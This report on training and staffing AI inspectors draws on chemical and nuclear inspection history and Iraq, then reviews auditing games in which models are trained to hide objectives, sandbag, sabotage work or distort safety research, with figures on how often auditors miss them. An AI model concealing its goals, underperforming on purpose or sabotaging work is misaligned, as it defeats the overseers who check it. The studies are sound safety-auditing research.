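The OPCW had to create an inspectorate quickly. According to its *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004), it trained 148 candidates over 20 weeks in 1997, the year its treaty took effect, and another 82 over 21 weeks in 1998. Only a few had any experience with chemical weapons or their production. Together, the two courses took about 4,700 trainee-weeks, or 90 person-years.

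The OPCW had no experienced inspectors of its own, so it relied on governments that had once made chemical weapons or had programmes to protect people against them. Much of the 1997 course took place in 14 countries. One was Russia, which had the world's largest declared stockpile, so Russia was helping to train the people who would soon inspect it. This was awkward but hard to avoid, because few others had the knowledge.

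By 2003, the OPCW needed replacement inspectors. It planned a course of 10 to 14 weeks, possibly including two to four weeks of practical work in member states. Discussions of the 2004 budget then made clear that there would be no new money to train additional inspectors. The OPCW cut the course to seven weeks and taught almost all of it at headquarters, using its own staff. It also hired the 20 recruits immediately, on three-year contracts, so it did not have to pay for the return journeys and daily allowances they would have received as candidates.

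The recruits spent the first four weeks on what all inspectors need, including the treaty, confidentiality, the chemistry of the weapons and the inspection equipment. They then took short courses on working with hazardous waste, fieldwork, and treating and decontaminating casualties. They split into four specialities for six days: chemical production, munitions, analytical chemistry, and health and safety. An AI inspectorate could also divide its recruits by speciality after a common introduction, since hardware inspectors and red-teamers need to understand each other but don't need the same practical skills.

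Staff spent 570 working days developing even this shortened course, or 28.5 days for each recruit. About 100 people contributed, and they prepared many of the lectures outside working hours. The course had 175 lectures, six tabletop exercises, and 14 case studies and other activities. Each recruit also received 5,000 pages of material, or about 100 pages a day for seven weeks, weekends included, which was more than anyone could have absorbed. The OPCW expected to reuse the work for later courses, so the development time per recruit would fall as long as the material stayed current.

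The short course was workable because the OPCW could now put new inspectors on teams with highly experienced colleagues, which had been impossible in 1997. Much of the practical training therefore moved from the classroom to real inspections. The OPCW also postponed in-depth training for challenge inspections, in which one country demands a short-notice inspection of another, and for investigations of alleged chemical attacks. Experienced inspectors could handle both in the meantime. A new AI inspectorate would have no experienced inspectors, and its first difficult case might come early.

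The OPCW later lengthened the course again. In December 2021, ten recruits completed a 12-week programme supported by five governments (OPCW, 2021). This was still eight weeks shorter than the first class's training.

### The seven-year limit

Since 2003, the OPCW has normally limited its staff to seven years of service to prevent a permanent bureaucracy from forming. Recruits bring recent knowledge from laboratories, chemical companies or armies, and posts open often enough for many countries to fill some of them. The limit may also make inspectors less likely to side with their hosts, because nobody deals with the same hosts for decades, although inspectors who know they must leave have a reason to please future employers.

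A seven-year limit on service means that the inspectorate steadily loses experience. If everyone stays for exactly seven years and the inspectorate replaces leavers evenly, one person in seven goes each year and the average inspector has three and a half years' experience. The nuclear weapons designers whom MacKenzie interviewed thought that a newcomer took five years to become useful. Inspection may be quicker to learn, but if qualifying took two years, as the NRC allows, it would use up more than a quarter of an inspector's permitted service.

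A tenure limit also makes it harder to rely on short training. The 2004 course worked because veterans could teach the recruits on the job, and a limit would remove those veterans. The problem is worse when an inspectorate hires most of its staff at once, because they all reach the limit together. Anyone who joined in the large class of 1997 would have reached seven years in about 2004. The OPCW expected to lose staff that year through "normal and managed attrition", so it was apparently controlling some of the departures. A new AI inspectorate that wanted a limit could spread out the departures by giving its first recruits contracts of different lengths.

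The IAEA has a similar formal rule. *Safeguards Training Officer (P4)*, an IAEA job advertisement that closed in January 2026, gives the maximum tour of service for professional staff as "normally" seven years. Under a strict limit, the agency would have to replace 50 of its 350 inspectors a year, but its two latest introductory classes had 11 people each. Either many inspectors stay longer than seven years or the 350 includes people who never took the introductory course as new recruits. The agency is still concerned about turnover, and its priorities for 2026 include preserving critical knowledge when staff leave.

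For AI, the right tenure limit probably depends on the job. A specialist in eliciting abilities from current models has knowledge that largely goes out of date within a few years, so replacing them with someone fresh from a developer may be a gain. But an interviewer or lead inspector gets better with every difficult host. A single limit for both would be simpler, but it would force out the people whose experience takes longest to replace.

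### What completing a course proves

The OPCW assessed its 2004 recruits through written examinations, practical tests and instructors' observations during exercises, and all 20 passed. But because everyone passed, the results don't show which recruits were better, and it is hard to tell whether the recruits were very good or the standard was low.

Passing also doesn't show that a recruit can find what a host has hidden. Someone can know the sampling rules, wear the protective suit correctly and write a good report, yet still overlook a locked room. Field experience doesn't show it either, because an inspector who finds nothing year after year may be visiting honest hosts or missing things, and the record looks the same in both cases. The inspectorate learns which it was only if evidence emerges later, as it did in Iraq.

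An inspectorate could directly measure how well recruits detect problems by planting discrepancies in a practice inspection. If 11 recruits each inspected a site with five hidden problems, their 55 chances to find one would be enough to distinguish a class that finds about 80% from one that finds half, but far too few to rank individuals. Running the exercise before and after the course would show how much it helped. Trainers would have to change the problems each time, or recruits would hear about them from the previous class.

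Until someone does this, the long record of nuclear and chemical training is good evidence that an inspectorate can train specialists from dozens of countries to follow a common procedure. It is much weaker evidence about how long a course needs to be. The IAEA's course has more than doubled in length since 2001, while the OPCW's shrank to a third of its original length and then partly recovered, and we can't tell from either change whether the inspectors became better or worse at finding things.

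### What an AI course could borrow

The practices that an AI inspectorate could copy most easily have little to do with nuclear or chemical technology. It could give recruits independence in stages, pair them with mentors, have them document a practice inspection as if it were real, and teach observation separately from technical knowledge. Other parts of the training depend on conditions that AI inspectors lack or have only in a weaker form.

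The subject matter of nuclear inspection is stable. Spent fuel will glow the same way when today's recruits retire, so the IAEA can spend six months training them. At its recent pace, OpenAI alone would release about two new models during a six-month AI course. Keeping the course current could also occupy one person nearly full-time. If it took 570 staff-days to develop and a third of it went out of date each year, revising it would take 190 staff-days a year.

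An inspectorate could divide the course, like the credentials, by how long the knowledge stays current. Law, evidence handling, interviewing, statistics and methods for calculating computing use change slowly, so recruits could learn them in a long introductory course. Short updates every few months could cover elicitation techniques and how particular models behave, similar to the NRC's courses on each manufacturer's reactors.

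Finding training sites would also be difficult. The IAEA can teach at working plants because governments let it in, and an AI inspectorate would need companies to do the same. Recruits could learn some skills, such as identifying chips, tracing cables and applying seals, in any large data centre with similar equipment. A frontier developer's internal systems are harder to replace, because recruits need to learn what normal work looks like there. The inspectorate could build a mock company with its own logs, models and records, and hire former engineers to play the staff.

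A mock company would be better than a borrowed power plant for testing whether recruits can find something hidden. Trainers can't easily hide plutonium in a working reactor, but they can delete a few lines from a log, understate the computing used in a training run, or train a small model to conceal an ability. They can then give every recruit an identical copy of the exercise. The best models have beaten AISI's Zero Energy range, but it might still be useful for teaching people to follow the route of an attack.

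Nuclear inspectors also have standard, tested instruments. The IAEA tried a new robotic viewer at several facilities before authorising inspectors to use it to check whether material was missing from spent fuel assemblies. Recruits can learn one device and know roughly how far to trust it. AISI's Inspect software gives AI testers a common set of tools, but a test's result still depends on who wrote the harness and how much computing power the model could use. An AI inspectorate could approve particular versions of its tools and record how often each one errs, but it would have to repeat the work whenever a new generation of models behaved differently. Many of the instruments for data centres still need research before anyone can train people to use them.

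Some training could start before an AI treaty or inspectorate exists. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and found that its database of public information was among the easiest to adapt. Twice a day, software collects and labels news, scientific papers, trade announcements and social media posts. Each analyst covers certain countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day confirming or discarding items and correcting the labels. A future AI inspector could do the same for a few companies and gradually learn what is normal for each.

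Krawec rates a hardware inventory, modelled on the lists of material that nuclear facilities must submit, as much less feasible for now, because it would need a central body with the power to demand one. That obstacle is political and has little to do with training. Once such a body existed, checking an inventory against the hardware in the racks would probably be one of the easier skills to teach.

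An international AI inspectorate would also need a traineeship like the IAEA's, and probably a larger one. Experience with frontier models is concentrated in a few companies, most of them in the United States and China. If the inspectorate required five years of that experience, nearly all its inspectors would come from the countries with the most to hide. Trainees from elsewhere could learn on open-weight models and then spend time at a testing institute, although nine or ten months would hardly replace years of work at a developer.

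The first class of AI inspectors would be the hardest to train, as the OPCW's first class was. The people able to teach it work mainly at AI developers, state institutes such as AISI and CAISI, and auditors such as METR. The inspectorate would have to borrow them, so developers' staff would be teaching the people who will inspect their employers. Using instructors from competing companies would help, since each has a reason to point out what the others might conceal. With no experienced inspectors to complete its training in the field, the first class would need a course closer in length to the OPCW's 20 weeks in 1997 than to its seven weeks in 2004. Much of that time should go to the hostile cases that the OPCW was able to postpone.

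## What the inspections in Iraq showed about staffing and diplomatic skill

UNSCOM's inspectors had no easier cases to learn on before they went into a country that was hiding weapons from them, and few had any training in inspection. When UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, the UN changed how it hired, paid and trained people for nearly the same job. Iraq later admitted much of what it had concealed, so we can see what the inspectors missed, which is rarely possible with other inspectorates.

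### Two ways to staff the same job

Governments lent UNSCOM almost all of its staff and went on paying their salaries. Most of the inspectors came from national laboratories or had advised their governments at disarmament talks in Geneva, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). UNMOVIC employed its own staff. Their UN contracts forbade them to take instructions from any government, as its chairman, Hans Blix, explained in *Introductory lecture* (2002). UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes the other main differences.

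| | UNSCOM (1991 to 1998) | UNMOVIC (in Iraq 2002 to 2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for others | Several weeks for everyone |
| Time to prepare | About two months | About two years |
| Extra inspectors | Whomever governments offered | A trained roster from more than 50 countries |
| Field work and analysis | The same people did both | Separate divisions |
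| Chief inspectors | From headquarters or outside | From headquarters only |

Borrowing experts from governments got very good people into Iraq quickly. Many governments sent their best in the early years, though later they tended to send less experienced people. Borrowing also raised suspicion about whom the inspectors really worked for. Iraq complained that UNSCOM was gathering intelligence for a few governments, and for a time it banned American inspectors. The complaint had some basis. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who helped lead the IAEA's nuclear inspections in Iraq, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that UNSCOM let certain missile inspectors plant sensors that had nothing to do with its mandate. He thinks this damaged UNSCOM's reputation beyond repair.

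Governments also recalled staff they had lent. Newcomers often made the follow-up visits and spent much of their time learning about sites and people that earlier inspectors already knew. Their inexperience mattered because the evidence at a factory with both civilian and military uses usually lies in small details. Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, argues in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996) that inspectors notice these details only if they understand the production process and know the history of Iraq's programmes. He therefore highly valued inspectors who returned for several missions. But UNMOVIC warns that the group of regulars should be large enough to keep one view from becoming fixed while the evidence is inconclusive.

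UNMOVIC could use its roster to look for a particular skill instead of taking whoever was available. Its mix of nationalities also made it hard for Iraq to accuse every team of serving the same government. However, no hiring system could increase the small number of countries with people who had produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk.

Experienced people were scarce inside UNMOVIC too. It had planned to rotate staff between the field and the analysis division so that inspectors and analysts would understand each other's work. Instead, the inspections and the reports to the Security Council needed the same few people at the same time, and the divisions fought over them. Taking chief inspectors only from headquarters must have made this worse. UNSCOM had avoided the conflict by giving both jobs to the same people, who knew the sites well but had little time to think about what they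 had found.

Terence Taylor, a former UNSCOM commissioner and chief inspector, proposed a compromise in which a small permanent staff would preserve knowledge of procedures and politics, and a roster of experts from industry and universities would provide scientific expertise. In *Building on the Experience* (2004), he wanted the UN to replace the roster's members as their fields changed. For AI, that might mean replacing them every year or two.

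The comparison between UNSCOM and UNMOVIC is good evidence of how each design worked from day to day, but almost no evidence of which one catches more cheating. UNSCOM worked for more than seven years against a government that was hiding large programmes. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months, when Iraq had few banned weapons left to find and was cooperating more because it hoped to avoid an invasion. UNMOVIC had also inherited UNSCOM's files and perhaps a third of its experienced staff, and it wrote the comparison itself.

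### The forgotten enrichment machines

In 1991, American intelligence analysts had pictures of large saucer-shaped objects in Iraq but could not work out what they were. Tucker reports that an informant helped identify them as electromagnets from calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by separating its isotopes according to weight. Hardly anyone had expected Iraq to use calutrons, because the United States had given up the method long before.

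Iraq had cover stories ready. It told inspectors that its enrichment plant at Tarmiya was a test site for high-voltage transformers, and that the first calutrons they saw were mass spectrometers. The second story was plausible because a calutron works on the same principle as a mass spectrometer, a common laboratory instrument. An inspector needed to know what an industrial version would look like to see that the story was false.

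Kelley thinks the IAEA's Iraq team would almost certainly have missed the enrichment plants without satellite images and American experts in the enrichment method. He was himself on loan from an American weapons laboratory, so he may give his colleagues too much credit. The images, the informant and the experts all contributed, so the episode can't show what any one of them would have achieved alone, but it does show that satellite images are of little use to people who can't interpret them.

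The IAEA had no centrifuge specialists either, so it borrowed them, mainly from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. They knew the case as well as the technology, because they had followed Iraq's purchases for years, and they went in looking for the serial numbers of particular machines. Other needs were harder to foresee. An American dam engineer checked a rumour that a construction site near Mosul was a cover for nuclear work, and French military divers searched the Tigris for the cooling pipes of a supposed hidden reactor. Neither search found anything suspicious. An inspectorate would not keep a dam engineer on its staff, but it should know how to get one within a week or two.

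### How the biological team became investigators

UNSCOM's first biological inspectors were highly qualified but misjudged the most important site. Iraq had declared Al Hakam, a plant in the desert, as a future factory for vaccines or single-cell protein, which is used in animal feed. Iraq used the four months between the declaration and the first inspection, in September 1991, to clean and repaint the plant. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work*, inspectors noticed the air defences, the bunker-like buildings and the weak business case. But the plant had so little protection against leaks that they assumed nobody would grow dangerous germs there.

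Iraq had accepted the risk. The inspectors were experts in biological warfare and had applied the safety standards of their own laboratories. They lacked a colleague from the vaccine or animal-feed industry who could have said whether Al Hakam made sense as the factory it was supposed to be.

The inspectors then understated their doubts when they wrote up the inspection. They called Al Hakam "highly suspicious" in the debriefing report, but wrote in the executive summary of the inspection report that there was "absolutely no evidence" of its taking part in a weapons programme, although they mentioned a concern about its future use. Both statements could be true, but a busy reader would take very different messages from them. UNMOVIC suspects that the summary delayed further inspections.

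As Iraq's false statements accumulated, the biological team stopped trying to confirm the declarations and began to treat them as evidence. Iraq had named only ten scientists in its programme. According to Tucker, inspectors noticed that the list had senior officials and technical staff but no middle managers, and concluded that Iraq was hiding people. They eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. At Al Hakam, they found that a drier for making a biological pesticide could produce particles that were too fine to settle on crops and the right size for people to inhale.

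The decisive evidence came from trade records. Iraq had imported large amounts of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and could not account for it. In July 1995, it admitted producing biological weapons agents at Al Hakam. This work required people who could trace orders, shipments and payments. More than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 branches of foreign banks had been involved in Iraq's weapons purchases, so there were many records that Iraq could not destroy.

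Earlier haste had made the forensic work harder. In September 1991, inspectors watched Iraq destroy empty bombs but did not record all the markings, and some of the bombs later turned out to be meant for biological agents. The new approach also had limits. Iraq had made a biological agent at an ordinary vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, which inspectors visited repeatedly from 1991. They saw that the plant could produce such agents but judged it legitimate because nobody had altered its original design. They took no samples there before 1995 and never questioned the staff. They learned that the agent had been made there only when Iraq admitted it, after Hussein Kamel, who had run the country's weapons industry, defected in August 1995.

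### Getting in and getting answers

Inspectors' rights in Iraq depended on a legal text that the UN had to draft within weeks. Iraq first rejected the text as an infringement of its sovereignty and accepted it in May 1991 only under heavy pressure from the Security Council. The text allowed inspectors to go anywhere without notice, copy documents, take samples and interview people, but they had to judge for themselves how hard to press for access at a particular site.

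Confronting Iraq sometimes worked. In September 1991, a mostly American team raided an office building and found nuclear documents, which Iraq refused to let it keep. The next day, the team raided another building and refused to hand over what it found. The inspectors spent several days surrounded in a car park before Iraq let them leave with the papers. The raids uncovered two progress reports on Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which guided inspections for years.

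At other times it was wiser to hold back. When informants claimed that Iraq had buried highly enriched uranium in graveyards, inspectors didn't dig, since disturbing the graves would have caused an uproar. Their technical knowledge mattered just as much, because it gave them reason to doubt the claim. Kelley explains that Iraq had never mastered producing the material and that inspectors had accounted for what it had imported.

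Interviewing was a weak point. UNMOVIC admits that inspectors often asked vague questions in the hope that a witness would reveal something by accident, which didn't work. When inspectors compared notes afterwards, they found that they had understood the same answers very differently. A clumsy question could also put a witness in danger from the Iraqi regime. UNMOVIC recommends that interviewers know the subject in detail, agree beforehand who will ask what and when, and test the recording equipment just before they start, since some of the recordings were useless.

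Many interviews depended on interpreters, who needed to know both the technology and the local Arabic. Two translators often read the same document differently. Interpreters could also be a security risk. When UNSCOM went to question Hussein Kamel in Jordan, he told its staff to remove their interpreter, saying the man worked for him.

Iraqi escorts accompanied inspectors on every site visit and filmed the interviews. Inspectors took roundabout routes to surprise inspections so the escorts would learn the destination as late as possible. Monitoring teams lived under these conditions for about three months at a time, in great heat and poor accommodation, and the chief inspector had to keep them working together. UNMOVIC therefore thinks academic and technical distinction should be secondary in choosing a chief inspector. Tucker looks for a mixture of diplomat, scientist and trial lawyer, which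 he admits is rare.

Cultural knowledge also affected the technical conclusions. Inspectors estimated how much biological agent Iraq could have made with its equipment, supplies and staff. They also needed to estimate how much it had probably made, but they gave too little thought to how productively its factories really ran. Cultural knowledge mattered for practical decisions too, such as including women in teams that had to search private homes or women's areas.

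### Keeping secrets and writing findings

Some inspectors showed Iraqi officials secret American drawings of sites to speed things up. The Iraqis adopted the building numbers from the drawings and then refused to explain how these matched their own. As a result, inspectors who later obtained Iraqi documents often could not tell which building a document referred to.

UNMOVIC had stricter rules on intelligence. Only the chairman and one office could receive it from governments, and nobody was to send any back. This protected UNMOVIC's independence, though governments that expected something in return may have shared less.

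Inspectors also had to reassure the host that they would not misuse or alter its data. In early 2003, a French-led team working for the IAEA made two copies of each computer drive from Iraqi trading companies and left one with the Iraqi authorities under an IAEA seal. The team also calculated a digital fingerprint that would change if anybody altered a single bit, so Iraq could prove any tampering. UNMOVIC had a similar rule for chemical and biological samples. Iraq got one portion, UNMOVIC kept another, and at least two outside laboratories tested the rest.

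An inspection report has to persuade governments that want different answers. Blix told trainees to report what they had seen, "nothing less and nothing more". He also insisted that a declaration without evidence remains unverified even if nobody can prove it false. After the mistake over Al Hakam, UNMOVIC recommended that reports use fixed terms for levels of confidence and leave room for dissenting views in the summary. It also wanted inspectors to collect the facts and a separate group to assess them.

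Outside experts helped UNMOVIC judge borderline cases. UN resolutions banned Iraqi missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and the Al Samoud-2 was near that limit. UNMOVIC convened an international panel, which studied the missile's design and test flights and judged that it could exceed the limit. The experts had too little information to reach a conclusion about another missile, the Al Fatah. UNMOVIC also discussed its reports with a College of Commissioners, a group of 16 advisers including people from all five permanent members of the Security Council. The commissioners could raise objections before a report reached the Council, but they had no vote and could not block it.

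### How UNMOVIC taught these skills

UNMOVIC's general course in early 2002 lasted almost five weeks. It covered Iraq's weapons programmes, earlier inspections, inspection methods and legal rights, as well as the country's history, culture and religions. By the end of it, UNMOVIC had given basic training to about 230 people. Many also took advanced courses in their speciality, and potential chief inspectors had separate training.

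Blix opened the course with practical advice on conduct. He said an inspector who is refused entry should explain why access matters, argue, protest, film the refusal and report it, and can phone for advice. Inspectors should never use force or shout. He described the manner he wanted with phrases such as "Firm – but correct" and "Friendly – but not cozy", and added that a joke can sometimes calm a tense moment.

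Inspectors can learn the limits on their conduct from a lecture, but they probably learn to keep to them only under pressure. UNMOVIC also saw a benefit in having future teammates work together before they reached Iraq. Nobody seems to have measured whether UNMOVIC's trained inspectors handled refusals or interviews better than UNSCOM's untrained ones, and UNMOVIC's time in the field was too short to provide much evidence.

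### When diplomacy gets in the way

Kelley argues that good relations can make inspectors less effective. UNSCOM was a temporary body with one task, whereas the IAEA knew it would have to work with Iraq for decades, which he thinks often made it less aggressive. From 1995 to 1998, the IAEA's Iraq team and the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors settled into a comfortable relationship. Each owed its existence to the other, and small steps let both show progress without ending the work.

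Inspectors can also lose rights by avoiding confrontation. The IAEA has the right to demand a special inspection when it doubts a country's declarations, but it has hardly ever used this right because the demand could cause a diplomatic crisis. Kelley considers the right effectively lost. He advises inspectors not to give their rights away, because they are hard to get back.

Cooperation does save a great deal of work, though. South Africa invited the IAEA to examine the nuclear weapons programme it had given up. Checking the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field, and reconciling the uranium accounts took hundreds more. The nuclear inspections in Iraq took roughly 3,000 person-days between 1991 and 1995. Cooperation must explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it, because Iraq's programme was different and the inspections there covered more.

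Toughness also did harm when it involved breaking the rules, as with the planted sensors. Kelley's evidence is mostly his own experience, but his argument fits the incentives. Courtesy does an inspectorate little harm unless its staff need the host's goodwill to keep their access or their jobs. An inspectorate could reduce that risk by having one group arrange the visits and another interpret the findings, which is close to what UNMOVIC tried.

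### Who inspects under other agreements

Iraq was unusual in having an international inspection body imposed on it after a war. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a short research sprint at Uppsala University, examined who does the inspecting under 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, the parties do the inspecting under 53% of the 38 mechanisms, a body set up by the treaty does it under 26%, and an existing outside body does it under 21%.

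International bodies matter most when trust has broken down. They account for only 21% of all mechanisms but carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, the checks that follow when somebody disputes a party's compliance. The sample is small, and the data describe what agreements provide for, so they don't show which inspectors found more.

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with governments overseeing AI companies and preparing an international inspectorate for later. That order seems sensible, but the data support it only by analogy. A company cannot inspect its government, so it cannot retaliate against unfair inspections the way two countries that inspect each other can. The data are more informative about a treaty between the United States and China. If it followed the usual pattern, each side would send its own officials. Nobody would expect them to be neutral, so the suspicion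 that ruined UNSCOM would matter less, but the two sides would still need a way to settle disagreements about what their inspectors had seen.

### What AI inspectors need for companies, and what can wait for a treaty

Inspectors who deal with companies need most of the interviewing skills that inspectors used in Iraq. An engineer at an AI developer may fear dismissal or a lawsuit rather than prison, but will be just as guarded, and a company lawyer may sit in the room as Iraqi escorts did. A vague question about safety will get a rehearsed answer, so interviewers need to read the logs first and ask about specifics, such as why a particular test stopped two days early.

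They also need to handle trade secrets in a way the company can check. The French method suits logs and internal messages, because the company keeps a sealed copy and can use it to prove any alteration. For a model's weights, an inspector could record the file's fingerprint and leave the file where it is. A matching fingerprint later would prove that nobody had changed the file, though the inspector would still have to confirm that it was the model in use.

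For AI inspectors, knowledge of the company's culture takes the place of knowledge of the country. They could easily repeat the mistake made at Al Hakam. An inspector who used to work at a careful developer might see a powerful agent running with almost no monitoring and assume that it can't be as capable as it looks, since nobody would take such a risk. Someone who has worked at several companies would be less likely to assume this.

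Legal skill matters more with companies than it did in Iraq, because a company can challenge an inspector's powers in court. European rules now also guarantee the company a chance to reply to the findings, so the findings must withstand its objections. They would be easier to defend if inspectors used fixed terms to state how confident they are and separated what they saw from what they inferred.

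Staff borrowed from rival AI companies raise the same doubts about loyalty as staff borrowed from rival governments did at UNSCOM. A developer will not speak freely in front of an engineer on loan from its main competitor. The inspectorate could send only its own employees into the developer's building and ask borrowed experts narrow technical questions outside it, without naming the developer. The blunting effect that Kelley describes is likely to be strongest at bodies such as AISI that have access only by agreement.

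Other skills become essential only under a treaty. Inspectors would need interpreters who understand machine learning in both languages, rules for receiving intelligence from governments, and teams whose mix of nationalities the parties accept. They would also have to protect witnesses from a state, which is much harder than protecting them from an employer, and write reports for governments that may want the inspection to fail. A national inspectorate has little reason to pay for any of this now except the interpreters, because they take years to train and the UN never had enough of them in Iraq.

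## Experiments on what auditors find and what helps them

Inspectors in the field rarely learn what they missed. In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model or a research project, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know the right answer, so they can count both the flaws that auditors find and the false alarms they raise. These games have shown that access and well-built tools can make a large difference, but they have shown much less about training because nobody has compared trained auditors with untrained ones.

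### The hidden objective

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents about the reward models' supposed biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases. The model then also exploited biases that had appeared only in the documents. Finally, the researchers trained it to conceal its objective when questioned.

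Four research teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found its hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not find it.

Access may explain the difference in results, but the teams also had different members. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. A fairer comparison would change only the access and keep the auditor's skill the same, which is hard with people because anyone who repeats an exercise already knows the answer.

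AI agents can play the 2025 auditing game repeatedly from the same starting point. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that solved the game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another program ran many copies and combined their findings. A single copy tended to fixate on its first idea. Tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were key to winning, which supports the idea that access also decided the game when humans played it. The agent is an imperfect stand-in for a person because it sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't. Anthropic had also used the same game to develop the agent, so its success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar case.

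### The same investigator with different tools

The 2025 game used only one model, so a team could have won because of some peculiarity in it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained all the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the behaviour.

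With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it extra techniques, such as writing the first words of the model's answer, but success stayed at about 35%, partly because the agent used them badly or ignored them. It left one technique unused in two-thirds of the runs where that technique was available. When a second AI model generated many varied inputs for the same techniques, success rose to between 52% and 58%.

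Some tools lowered the agent's success rate. When it could read summaries of tests that another program had already run, it asked the model roughly a third as many questions and wasted many of them on ideas from the summaries, and its success rate fell to 30.9%. A technique meant to make the models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

The way a model was trained to acquire and hide its behaviour affected success as much as the tools did. Average success ranged from 51.3% for the easiest kind of training to 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool added more than about two percentage points. An inspector examining a real model won't know which of these models it resembles. The ranking of tools also changed within two months, when *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reported better results than any earlier tool on the same models. Its method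 is an add-on trained to make a model describe the behaviours it has learned.

The investigator in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a person might have made better use of the raw techniques. Every model in the set also had a hidden behavior, so the results can't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none. Still, the results give an inspectorate a good reason to employ engineers who turn research techniques into tools for their colleagues, because access to a technique achieved almost nothing until someone had done that work.

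### Accusing the innocent

False alarms were a serious problem in a game run by AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four researchers five models to examine. Two were sandbagging (hiding their true ability during tests). The other three were not, but the organisers had given two of them odd habits to mislead the team.

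The team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It mistook all three non-sandbagging models for sandbaggers, and the only model it was confident about deploying was a sandbagger.

The organisers then allowed the team to train the models and gave it 80 more person-hours. Training on a single correct worked example revealed the hidden ability of the sandbagger the team had missed, and the team changed its verdict. It also cleared one innocent model, but it had lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger, so it finished with two of five verdicts correct. The same method would probably have exposed that sandbagger too, but the team ran out of time before applying it to the relevant test.

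More access helped, but several of the errors were errors of judgement. One innocent model was a copy of the team's small trusted reference model, padded to look larger. The team expected a more capable model, so it found the ordinary mistakes suspicious and put the chance of sandbagging at 95%, though it probably exaggerated because the rules rewarded confident answers. A tool that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity also gave the team good evidence against the sandbagger it first missed, but the team didn't trust the tool enough to rely on it.

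In an easier practice game, the team had accused no innocent models and had caught one of the two sandbagging models. Its results on simple cases evidently did little to predict how it would do against a determined opponent. Trainees should probably also examine many innocent models, including strange ones, because someone who has studied only guilty models will find something suspicious in almost any system.

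A single experienced auditor did much better when the sabotage was overt. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to damage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

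The agent's overall reports exposed only one of the three models that were sabotaging. It had usually flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher judged all five models correctly, finding the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. Random guessing would get all five right only one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the game had only one human auditor, who already knew Anthropic's models and methods, so it doesn't show how a newcomer from an inspectorate would have done.

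### Sabotaged research

Inspectors will also have to judge a developer's own safety research, which may be wrong by accident or by design. Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, tested 25 human auditors on this task in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). A researcher carried out ten projects honestly, then repeated most of them with planted flaws that distorted the main conclusion. In most of the 104 audits, the auditor had detailed records of the work, AI assistants, unlimited computing power for new experiments and two audits written by an AI model. Auditors could spend up to 90 minutes of active work on each audit.

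The auditors did little better than guessing. They flagged 30 of the 55 sabotaged projects they saw and 17 of the 49 honest ones, using 50% suspicion as the threshold. At these rates, if only one project in a hundred were sabotaged, fewer than 2% of flagged projects would be sabotaged. The auditors fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of their chances to do so, and their final probability estimates were slightly less accurate than answering 50% every time.

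Practice had no clear effect, even though the auditors learned the right answer after each audit. Among the fifteen who described their background, those who knew more about machine learning or AI safety did not clearly do better. Some of the groups compared had only one or two members, so the study can't show that experience is useless, and Shenoy and colleagues still think that auditors with more safety research experience might do much better. But an inspectorate can't use these results to justify requiring years of experience.

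Adding people seemed to help more than adding time. Three separate half-hour audits together earned 39% of the available credit for finding major flaws, compared with 25% for one 90-minute audit. This gain depends on someone being able to pick the correct explanations out of the three reports. The auditors also knew from the start that they had 90 minutes, which may have affected how they used the first 30. An inspectorate could easily test the idea by having several people look briefly at the same records before anyone studies them at length.

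The best AI models probably found more of the flaws than people did, although they could not run experiments.

| Auditor | Ranks a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one | Flaws fully identified | Score with half credit for partial answers | Same score, best of two reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 59% | 17% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 26% | 33% | 42% |
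| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% | 32% | 37% | 46% |

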